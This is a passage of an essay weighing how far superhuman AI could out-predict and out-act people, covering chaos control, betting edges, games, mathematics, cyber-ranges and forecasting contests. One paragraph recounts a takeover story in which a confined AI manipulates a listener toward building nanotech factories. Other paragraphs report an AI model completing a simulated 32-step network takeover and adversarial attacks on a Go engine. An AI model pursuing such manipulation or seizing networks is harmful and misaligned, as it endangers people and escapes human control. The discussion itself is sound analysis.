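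2. Measure how quickly the system leaves that orbit, and how the orbit shifts when one slightly changes some adjustable setting, such as a valve.
3. Leave the setting alone until the system happens to pass close to the orbit.
4. Change the setting by the small amount that brings the system back toward the orbit, and repeat this on every pass.

A one-line example shows the arithmetic. The logistic map, a standard toy model of a population that changes from year to year, is the rule

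*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ).

At *r* = 3.8 the map is chaotic. It has a fixed point at *x* ≈ 0.737, where *x* stays the same at every step, but each step multiplies any small deviation from that point by −1.8. A deviation of 0.0001 therefore grows to the size of the map's whole range in about 15 steps, and nobody who knows *x* only to that precision can predict further ahead.

Changing *r* by a small amount δ*r* moves the next value of *x* by 0.194 δ*r*. To cancel a deviation δ*x*, the controller chooses δ*r* so that −1.8 δ*x* + 0.194 δ*r* = 0, which gives δ*r* ≈ 9.3 δ*x*. A deviation of 0.0001 therefore requires changing *r* by about 0.02%. In a computer run, Dubé and Després used such corrections to hold *x* in place for 2,000 steps, then did the same for several longer orbits.

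They also controlled a simulation close to Heninger's idealized pinball table, in which a ball moves without friction inside a closed, lopsided boundary. By slightly changing the boundary's shape at the right moments, they kept the ball on repeating paths of four, five and nine bounces for 5,000 rounds each, or at least 20,000 bounces per path. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces applies to a player who launches the ball and can then only watch.

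If uncertainty grows fivefold at every bounce, predicting the ball's path takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per bounce. Predicting 12 bounces takes about 28 bits. The player needs all of them at launch, and physics prevents the player from having many more. A controller also needs about 2.3 bits per bounce, but can collect them while the ball is moving.

Engineers call the general version the data-rate theorem. *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer* (Kawan, 2020) explains that a controller can stabilize a linear system only if it receives information faster than a minimum rate, which depends on how fast the system's instabilities grow. How much an agent has to know about a system also depends on the agent's goal. Kawan's own results concern nonlinear systems that the controller only has to keep inside some region. The controller may then need less information,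 because part of the instability only moves the system around within the region. If the system is naturally drawn to a chaotic motion inside the region, the controller may need no information at all.

Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, 2006), an encyclopedia article, describes a chemical reactor whose output varies chaotically although the inflow is steady. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average yield is a weighted average of the yields on its periodic orbits, so some orbits yield more than the average. Small changes at one valve can keep the reactor on one of these better orbits. Experimenters have used the method on lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions.

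In 1985 NASA achieved the first spacecraft encounter with a comet by redirecting an old probe with little fuel left. According to Ott, this was possible only because the probe's free motion in the gravity of the Earth and Moon was chaotic, so small burns could change its path greatly.

The method's conditions are demanding, though. Someone must be able to measure the system repeatedly and adjust a setting that affects it. Ott and colleagues found that halving the largest allowed push more than doubles the average wait before the system comes close enough to the orbit. Rare shocks knock the system off its orbit until it wanders back, and frequent shocks make the method useless. *Controlling Hamiltonian chaos* explains that the original method also needs changes before it works on systems that conserve energy, such as the frictionless ball.

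Control with limited prediction also requires a controller that is fast enough for the system. For systems that move as fast as the controller can measure and react, *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes calculating each push one or more cycles in advance, which brings back some need for prediction.

Dubé and Després report that early euphoria about controlling the brain had given way to "a healthy skepticism", because complex natural systems are noisy and may not be strictly chaotic. They list finance among the applications, with the comment "not confirmed!" The theory proves that unpredictable systems can be controlled, but it provides little evidence that anyone could steer an economy this way.

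### The pinball player who avoids chaos

Heninger concluded from his pinball calculation that a player who cannot predict the ball cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Critics replied that professionals have such a strategy, which is to keep to the predictable ramps. One critic claimed that the best players can keep a ball in play for days, until they tire. Others pointed out that someone who badly needed a high score would tamper with the machine, such as by moving the ball with a magnet. AI Impacts concedes part of this, saying that an AI could outplay people by reacting faster or by avoiding chaotic shots.

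A more general reply is that speed, accurate prediction and strong intervention can substitute for one another. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is highly chaotic, but fairly simple control systems can confine it because they react before small disturbances become large. Another critic objected that people have achieved a great deal while living among the same chaotic systems, so the chaos argument implies a limit on future machines only if people have already found most of the regularities worth using. That assumption is step 2, which chaos theory does not establish.

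These replies seem right about agents that stay in contact with the system they are trying to influence, but weaker when the agent acts once and then loses contact. AI Impacts describes a familiar story in which an AI system confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice, starting a chain of events that ends in factories for deadly nanotechnology. AI Impacts considers such a plan ridiculous because somewhere along the chain the outcome would depend on something chaotic. An AI system with continuing access could watch what happened and revise its plan. AI Impacts notes that even weather can be partly controlled by seeding clouds, but only if someone adjusts the inputs daily.

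Opponents are also harder to control than a laser, because a rival who sees an intervention can undo it. The rival can also make some choices at random, and no amount of intelligence would help predict those.

### Small edges and many bets

An agent whose predictions are barely better than chance can still do very well if it acts on them often enough. Suppose a gambler wins 52% of her bets at even money. Her edge, or average profit, is four cents per dollar staked. Her Brier score would show almost no skill, since forecasting 52% instead of 50% improves the expected score by only 0.02², or 0.0004.

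John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out in 1956 how much such a gambler should stake if she wants her money to grow as fast as possible in the long run. At even money, the best fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 4% of whatever she has at the time. A win multiplies her wealth by 1.04 and a loss multiplies it by 0.96, so the average growth per bet, in logarithms, is

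0.52 ln 1.04 + 0.48 ln 0.96 ≈ 0.0008.

Over 10,000 bets this adds up to 8, so a typical gambler with this edge ends with *e*⁸, or about 3,000, times her original money. Luck still matters a great deal, and about 2% of such gamblers would end with less than they started with.

A rival who wins 51% of the time should stake 2% of her money on each bet. Her growth is then 0.0002 per bet, and after 10,000 bets she typically has about seven times her original money. The better gambler wins only one percentage point more often but typically ends up with about 400 times as much money as the rival. If the better gambler is a machine and the rival is a trained person, step 3 is true of their predictions but not of their results.

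Richard Grinold's "fundamental law of active management", which he published in 1989, makes a similar point about investment. A manager's information ratio is her average return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. According to the law,

information ratio = skill × √(number of independent bets per year),

where skill is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the outcomes. An analyst with a skill of 0.1 who makes 25 bets a year has a ratio of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A program with a skill of only 0.02 that makes 2,500 bets has a ratio of 0.02 × 50 = 1. It does twice as well as the analyst although its individual forecasts are much worse.

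The law assumes that the bets are independent, that skill is the same on each of them, and that the manager can size every bet as she likes without trading costs. Independence matters most. If every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.01, then *N* bets count as only *N*/(1 + 0.01(*N* − 1)) independent ones, so even a million bets count as fewer than 100. The program's 2,500 bets count as about 96, and its ratio falls to 0.2. The analyst's 25 bets count as about 20, which puts her ahead with a ratio of 0.45.

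Kelly's gambler can also ruin herself by overestimating her edge. If she believes she wins 55% of the time, the formula sets her stake at 10% of her money. If her true rate is 52%, her average growth is −0.001 per bet, and after 10,000 bets she has typically lost more than 99.99% of her money. In repeated betting, an error of three percentage points can turn a large gain into a near-total loss, though Narayanan and Kapoor counted poor calibration among the minor human failings.

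Success also makes further growth harder. A gambler who began with $10,000 would typically have about $30 million after 10,000 bets and would be staking $1.2 million on each bet. Somebody has to take the other side, and large orders move prices. Since the gambler's edge is four cents per dollar, a price four cents per dollar worse removes it.

Many important decisions happen only once. A government deciding whether to go to war cannot make the choice 10,000 times and get the average result. If its adviser raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 52%, the advice is worth having, but the result will still depend mostly on luck.

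### Speed and copies

An AI system could gain from repetition and feedback even if each of its decisions were no better than a person's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the computers used to train a powerful AI system could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He describes the copies as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could work separately or together.

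Acting faster makes control easier because errors have less time to grow between corrections. On a table where uncertainty about the ball's path grows fivefold per bounce, a controller who can act only at every third bounce has to correct errors that have grown 125-fold. Acting at every bounce limits that growth to fivefold, so the controller can manage with a measurement 25 times less precise.

An AI system can make more decisions at once by running more copies. By Grinold's law, making a hundred times as many independent decisions at the same level of skill multiplies the information ratio by ten. A human organization can hire more people, but they take years to train, while a trained model can be copied almost immediately.

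But copies of one model have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes. If their errors on a question have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated bets implies that a million copies are worth only about two independent opinions. Copies therefore help much more when they work on different problems than when they all vote on one.

### Trying many things and keeping the best

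In the search for a drug, a proof or an invention, one success can make up for thousands of failures, provided that someone can recognize it. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. A team that makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success. A system that makes 10,000 attempts, each with the same chance, is almost certain to succeed at least once.

The calculation assumes a reliable check, and unreliable checks become worse as the search grows. About 10 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. If the check wrongly passes 1% of the failures, it also passes about 100 bad results, so only one in eleven passing results is real. Massive search therefore works well for mathematical proofs that a computer can verify, but poorly for a ten-year business plan, which can only be tested by carrying it out.

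Amodei thinks biology has many targets worth searching for. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. Many of them are new tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck.

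That last clue is less convincing than the delay over CRISPR, since scientists who have made one discovery also attract money and good colleagues. The tenfold figure is a judgment by someone who has worked in biology and also runs a company that sells AI. Still, seeing the use of CRISPR earlier required connecting facts that were already available, not predicting anything chaotic. More searchers with more time would probably have done it sooner.

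### Amodei's limits on what intelligence can do

Amodei borrows from economics to ask when more intelligence stops helping. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so extra pilots are of little use once it runs out of planes. He proposes to measure the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task and what else the task requires. He lists five other factors:

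- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose among them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, even very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than people and computers can today.
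- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow down changes that would work technically.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence allows travel faster than light.

Suppose a research project takes ten years, four spent thinking and six waiting for experiments to finish. If AI does the thinking 100 times faster, the project still takes a little over six years. Shortening it further requires running fewer experiments, running more of them at once, or finding a quicker kind.

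Amodei writes that intelligence is "initially heavily bottlenecked" by other factors, but he expects AI to work around them gradually, although some will never disappear. For example, a better laboratory method might replace slow animal experiments with tests on cells, and AI could help build the particle accelerator that physicists lack. He accepts the limit on predicting chaotic systems but still forecasts enormous progress in medicine within five to ten years of powerful AI, because he doesn't think most of that progress depends on such predictions.

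Amodei also uses these factors to argue that self-improving AI would change the world less than one might imagine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubts anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The objection has some force, since Amodei expects intelligence to get around many of them and offers no method for calculating how long that would take. A more capable system could even shorten a ten-year clinical follow-up by finding an earlier sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

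## Measured gaps in games, mathematics and computer security

Few of Amodei's limits apply to board games. Progress in chess doesn't depend on how fast cells grow or on regulatory approval, and a chess program can generate as much data as it needs by playing itself. If machines can get far ahead of people anywhere, they should be able to do so in domains like this.

### Chess

Chess players measure their strength in Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A player with a lead of *D* points over her opponent has an expected score per game of

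*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The last figure could mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games.

Magnus Carlsen tops the December 2026 list of the international chess federation, FIDE, with a rating of 2804. According to Sportal.bg, in *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*, his lead over the next two players is 12 points, the smallest since January 2019. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays chess engines against one another, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in its May 2026 blitz list, which draws on nearly two million games. If the two ratings were on the same scale, Stockfish would lead Carlsen by 988 points and have an expected score of 0.997, so Carlsen would get about one draw in 150 games.

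The FIDE and CCRL ratings are not on the same scale, though. FIDE's players and CCRL's engines play within their own groups, and hardly any recent games connect the two. Ratings can differ a lot even between lists from the same testers. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. The figure of 988 is therefore rough, but nobody doubts that the engine would win.

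The highest human chess rating has hardly risen in a generation, from Garry Kasparov's 2851 in 1999 to Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. Elo ratings only compare players with their contemporaries, so players may still have improved. People learned from engines even as they fell further behind them. An article in the *British Journal of Psychology* (2024) reported that elite players' decisions got better as engines spread, most clearly among young players.

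Even so, the gaps between engines are getting harder to see, because strong engines mostly draw. Schröder reports in *Diary STC rating list* that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines, winning 8,937, losing 1,358 and drawing 16,705, for a score of 64%. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 100 points. Stockfish won 87% of the games that were not drawn, which corresponds to a lead of about 330 points.

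Strong chess engines draw more often than chess programs in general. Draws make up 46% of the games in CCRL's blitz list, which covers 2,782 programs of all strengths, but 64.5% of the 243,600 games in *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), a test of leading engines. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* says that gains in ordinary Elo also shrink as engines get more time to calculate. He suggests rating engines by wins and losses alone, or starting games from positions where one side is already close to winning.

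The likely reason is that chess is a draw when both sides play perfectly. Nobody has proved this for the full game, although computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer. Suppose a perfect player beat today's best engine in one game out of ten and drew the other nine. Its average score would be 0.55, which corresponds to a rating only 35 points higher. When an engine is already this hard to beat, even a much more capable successor can gain few rating points.

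The engines' lead over people has a different limit, because an expected score cannot exceed 1. Stockfish's score against them is probably already above 0.99, so further progress can show up only in games where people get a head start. Some versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero, for example, specialize in playing without one of their knights and have beaten grandmasters at fast time controls.

### What became of human-engine teams

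For a while, human help improved the play of chess engines. In 2005 a website ran a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help. Several grandmasters entered with strong computers, but two American amateurs with three computers won. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs' skill was in deciding which engine to trust and which lines to examine more deeply.

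That skill lost most of its value as engines improved. The closest equivalent of a permanent freestyle tournament is now correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and the world federation allows engines. Most top-level games are drawn, so a person with an engine can still compete. But this is weak evidence that she contributes anything, because an engine playing alone would also draw most of its games.

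### Go

Go has no such ceiling from draws, because one player receives compensation that includes half a point. Its handicap system also measures large gaps in skill by letting the weaker player place two to nine stones before the stronger one moves.

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Less than two years later, Tencent's program Fine Art gave Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, a two-stone head start and won. When Lee retired in December 2019, he played three farewell games against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first with a two-stone head start, lost the second without one, and lost the third with two stones again.

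Four games, some even and some with a handicap, are a small sample, but they suggest that the best Go professionals were about two stones weaker than the best programs, or perhaps a little more. Among amateurs, one stone corresponds roughly to one rank, so two stones is the gap between club players two ranks apart. The gap looks small in stones but large in win rate, because at this level a few small inaccuracies are enough to lose almost every even game.

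Engines also have some weaknesses that the average gap doesn't show. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, a freely available Go engine that plays far above professional strength. The program found a way of surrounding groups of stones that KataGo misjudged. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the research group, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Ordinary players counter the trick easily, so KataGo was worse than they are at this kind of position, though still much better at Go overall. Pelrine needed a machine to discover the weakness, so the result is a better case for humans aided by machines than freestyle chess now provides.

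### Poker

Chance plays no part in chess or Go, so supporters of the argument from noise can accept everything above. Poker is a harder case for them. The players don't know each other's cards, the deal is random, and a beginner sometimes beats a professional.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, 2019) introduced Pluribus, a program that played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days at a table with five professionals, each of whom had won more than a million dollars.

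Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. With a big blind of $100, the program's edge was $4.80 a hand. Professionals regard this as a high win rate against strong opponents. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the edge was 1.9 standard errors above zero and narrowly passed the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used.

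A method called AIVAT kept the standard error that low by removing much of the luck from the results. For example, if the program receives a very strong hand, AIVAT subtracts roughly what a player would expect to win with those cards. It makes similar corrections for the shared cards and for the program's own random choices. These corrections don't change the long-run average, but they make the results vary much less.

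According to the research team, AIVAT reduced the number of hands they needed about tenfold. Without it, the standard error after 10,000 hands would have been about √10 times larger, or 79 thousandths, well above the edge of 48 thousandths. Putting that edge two standard errors above zero takes about 11,000 hands with AIVAT and 110,000 without. At the experiment's pace, 110,000 hands would take more than four months of daily play.

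Luck has an even larger effect over a single evening. With the same figures, Pluribus would have about a 52% chance of being ahead after 100 hands and a 73% chance after 10,000. Someone who watched it for one night would have almost no evidence of its advantage over the people at the table.

Poker therefore shows that people can have a good deal of room to improve even in a domain full of chance. Pluribus had no information that its opponents lacked. The professionals had trained for years and played for money, but they were still some way from making the best use of the cards they could see. According to step 2 of the four-step argument, people are already close to the best use of the available information in many practical tasks.

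Poker is unusual among noisy domains because everyone knows the exact probabilities of the deal. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself for eight days on a single server, using about $150 of rented computing. An AI cannot learn about elections this way, because no one can replay an election many times with the candidates in different positions.

Poker also limits how much a better player can gain. In 2015 a group at the University of Alberta computed a strategy for two-player limit hold'em, a simpler version of the game, that was so close to perfect that an opponent could play against it for a lifetime without reliably showing a profit. A better program could gain almost nothing against it. Since then, professionals have begun to study larger versions of poker with programs called solvers, which calculate near-perfect play for particular situations. If they make fewer mistakes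 as a result, a machine can win less from them, even if it improves too.

### Mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems were behind the best people until recently. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard, but none solved the hardest problem. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog on AI forecasting, several systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 in July 2026. Perfect scores are weak evidence of the size of any gap between AI and people, because some students also get them and the contest can't distinguish between those who reach the maximum.

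FrontierMath Tier 4 is a much harder set of 50 problems, which the research institute Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians, with answers that a computer can check. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

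The two scores come from different editions of the test. Epoch published a corrected edition with 43 problems in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including the easier tiers. But the corrections can't account for a rise this large. A more important limitation is that somebody had to know each answer in advance. The test can show that one system matches many specialists in their own fields, which no single mathematician could do, but it has no problems too hard for all of them.

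Open problems avoid this limitation. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand questions, many of them unanswered when he died in 1996, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of them. In early 2026 a Google DeepMind team used its Gemini model on 700 problems that the database listed as open, and resolved 13. The system found published solutions to eight of these and produced what seemed to be new solutions to the other five.

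That is a success rate of less than 1% for new solutions, and the team concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The wrong answers also took a lot of work to rule out. Mathematicians graded 200 candidate solutions and found fundamental flaws in 137. Many of the others were correct only under a reading of the problem that Erdős clearly did not intend.

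Progress sped up within months. Planned Obsolescence reports that by mid-August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs, though it relies on a list of solved questions that an AI model compiled. In January, the blog's author gave only a 20% chance that an AI system would write a paper fit for a leading mathematics journal by the end of the year. She now thinks this has happened "in spirit". Readers objected that the systems could not explain their results well enough to write the paper on their own, and she accepts that this makes the forecast ambiguous.

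In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many had computer-checked proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If a referee needed a week for each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 14 years. Until mathematicians have read them, the number of manuscripts mainly measures how fast the model writes. Checking a proof by computer also doesn't establish whether the theorem was worth proving.

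The gap between people and machines in mathematics is hard to state as one number. Mathematicians still choose most of the questions, but machines now clearly lead on hard ones with known answers. Machines have also produced new results on open questions faster than almost anyone expected, but these successes came from a very large number of attempts, and the failures are seldom published.

### Computer security

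The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures progress in computer security partly with a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

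These figures compare the models with a fixed course, so they do not show that the models are far ahead of people the way Stockfish is. An expert can also finish the course. The models' advantages are that they can run many attempts at once and don't get tired. The simulation was also easier than many real networks, because nobody was defending it and the models faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

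When a defender is active, the outcome of an attack depends on both sides, and the defender can use AI too. Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could greatly extend the use of software with a mathematical proof of its security. If a program has no flaw of a certain kind, even an extremely capable attacker cannot find one. But most software has no such proof, and an attacker needs only one way in.

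### Whether speed explains the gaps

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the machine's advantage in chess to speed. A simple way to test this is to look at machines that were fast but had no other strengths.

Go is the best example. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Computers became far faster over the next fifteen years, but Go programs still could not beat professionals without a large handicap. Go has too many possible moves for a program to search blindly, and for a long time nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead. AlphaGo overcame this with neural networks trained to judge positions and suggest moves.

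DeepMind later measured the contributions of the neural network and search separately. AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned entirely from playing itself, had a rating of 5,185 on DeepMind's own scale. When it chose moves using only its neural network, without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055. The version that had beaten the European champion, a professional, was rated 3,144 with search. So the network alone played at roughly professional strength, and search added more than 2,000 points.

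Speed explains much, but not all, of computers' advantage over people in chess. In DeepMind's published match, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, yet AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6. Its better judgment of which positions to examine outweighed Stockfish's thousandfold advantage in speed. Both programs were still vastly faster than any person and would be much weaker without that speed, but speed helps only when a program has good judgment to guide it.

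Mathematics fits the speed explanation even less well. Computers have been able to carry out billions of logical steps a second for decades, but until recently they proved few theorems that mathematicians cared about. People had plenty of time too, since the Erdős problems had been available for at least thirty years. Many of those problems lacked attention from someone who knew the right technique. A machine that has read most of the literature and can try hundreds of problems in parallel easily supplies this attention. One could call that speed as well, but then speed matters in a great deal of work outside games, and Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that it seldom matters in the real world becomes much less plausible.

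### What the wide gaps have in common

Another explanation is that these domains have exact rules, easy simulation, quick feedback and enough depth for further search to help. A program can try something, learn within seconds whether it worked, and repeat this millions of times. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI development in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. AlphaZero improved by playing itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars went through a comparable loop for more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

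All four conditions seem to matter. Tic-tac-toe meets the first three but has no depth, so the gap is zero. Poker meets all four, even though it involves a lot of luck. Mathematics has exact rules and great depth, and AI systems improve fastest on problems where a computer can check the answer. The security simulation also fits, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

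Other games show that the conditions are not sufficient. *Slay the Spire* is a single-player card game that has exact rules, gives fast feedback and takes little compute to run. But Planned Obsolescence describes an AI agent that used software built for the game and won only 6 of 10 runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels higher. A top human player would do far better after 50 hours of practice. Claude Opus 4.7 took about 112,000 steps over several months to finish *Pokémon Red*, a children's game, in May 2026. A month later, a newer model finished a remake in about 50 hours.

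These were general-purpose models that had not trained specifically on the game, whereas AlphaZero had played millions of games of chess before its match. When a task has exact rules and takes little compute to simulate, developers can build a system far better than people, but they still have to train it for that task.

The same blog provides a rough test of the explanation outside games. In January 2026 its author made forecasts in five areas. By August, AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while logistics and video were roughly on track. She saw no sign that an AI system could organize a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, even though people would pay for it. A wedding has vague rules and no simulator, and the organizer gets only one chance to see whether the plan works. She warns that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favor AI systems,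 so the contrast across the whole economy may be larger.

### Gaps that grow and gaps that are capped

The gap between people and machines in chess, Go and poker cannot widen much further, because people are already almost as far behind as these games allow. Chess engines already get nearly every point against people, so their results cannot improve much. A better Go program may be able to give a professional another handicap stone, but with enough stones the professional would beat even perfect play, and some professionals used to guess that about four would be enough. In poker, a program's winnings are limited to the money that people lose through their mistakes.

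Some other apparent limits come from the test itself. Nobody can score above 100% on FrontierMath or complete more than 32 steps in the simulated network, so a maximum score shows only that the gap is at least as large as the test can measure. A harder test may show that the system is much further ahead, or that people are still better at something the old test left out.

Open mathematics has no known ceiling of either kind. Mathematicians can always ask a harder question, and each new theorem gives both people and machines more to build on. If AI systems continue to improve, the gap in mathematics could grow to include results that no person would have reached in a lifetime. Computer security probably lies between mathematics and the games. Attackers can keep finding more complicated flaws as long as programmers keep writing flawed software, but any particular system has a finite number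 of flaws, and its owners can fix the ones they find.

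## Forecasting tournaments between people and AI

Political forecasting has almost none of the conditions that let machines pull far ahead of people in chess. Wars and elections follow no exact rules, nobody can replay them, and their results may take months. Chance matters, as in poker, but nobody knows the odds. Narayanan, Kapoor and Alexander all treat political forecasting as a test of whether human judgment can stay competitive with superhuman AI. The best human forecasters were still clearly ahead in mid-2025, but the best AI systems were about level with them by the end of 2026.

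The strongest AI entrants in these contests are usually programs built around one or more general language models, rather than plain chatbots. Such a program typically breaks a question into smaller ones, searches the news, discards old or irrelevant results, and combines several forecasts.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling in templates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms where people have already put a probability on the event. Forecasters see that probability, or price, as it stood ten days before their deadline.

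The human results all come from one round, which 39 superforecasters answered on 21 July 2024. The benchmark uses their median forecast. AI systems have answered new rounds since then, so today's systems and the superforecasters have no market questions in common. To compare them, the benchmark takes a forecaster's Brier score on each market question and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. Lower scores are better. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market prices 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.0173. These figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous, unreviewed forum post that recalculates the scores from the benchmark's published code and data.

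In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On the overall score, the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

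A test that finds no difference may have too little data to detect one. Dominus puts Cassi's adjusted score on market questions at −0.0220, with a 95% interval from −0.0403 to −0.0055. The superforecasters' interval runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Cassi therefore leads by about 0.005, plus or minus about 0.024, so the superforecasters could be 0.02 ahead or Cassi could be 0.03 ahead. These are large margins in forecasting, where Metaculus's professionals beat someone who always says 50% by only 0.13.

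AI has a clearer lead on dataset questions. Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters by July on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many dataset questions mainly require looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but several of its objections are sound. It points out that ForecastBench compares steadily improving AI systems to a human result from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although a randomized trial had found that teams of forecasters beat individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams, so even a clear AI win on ForecastBench would not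 settle that part of it.

The 2024 superforecaster baseline could favor either side. Superforecasters may have improved since then, especially by using AI, in which case the comparison overstates how well AI systems do against them. But the adjusted score measures how much a forecaster improves on the market, so if market prices have also become more accurate, an AI system now has to forecast better to get the same score. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

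Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the prices they are shown. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus tested this more broadly by scoring the strategy of submitting the price unchanged, which gets 70.9 on the benchmark's 100-point index, where higher is better. The benchmark's own baseline models get 51.5 without the price, about what a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. With the price they get 68.1, so they would score higher if they copied it instead of adjusting it.

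Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. With so many tests, one or two entries would appear to beat the market by luck, and after a standard correction for this, none did. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, with index scores of 76.6 and 75.6. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so luck is a less likely explanation for their scores than for those of an entry picked afterwards.

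Copying market prices alone therefore cannot explain Cassi's result. Even copying the later, more accurate prices from the day forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. But the superforecasters saw the prices too, so on this half of the benchmark both sides started from a human crowd's judgment and tried to improve on it. They often had little room to do so, because half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster who correctly says 0% when the price is 5% improves their Brier score by only 0.0025, so a large difference in skill could look small on these questions.

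Good Judgment prefers a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but one correct call is weak evidence, because a forecaster who always says 100% will look good until the first miss. The superforecasters' lead over a market at 92% was also only 0.0064 Brier points.

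### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of these problems by asking people and AI systems the same new questions each season. Metaculus's professional forecasters have excellent records on the platform and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. In spring 2026, ten of them answered 99 questions drawn at random from a larger tournament for AI systems, or bots. The topics ranged from politics and war to Tesla's deliveries and the price of gasoline.

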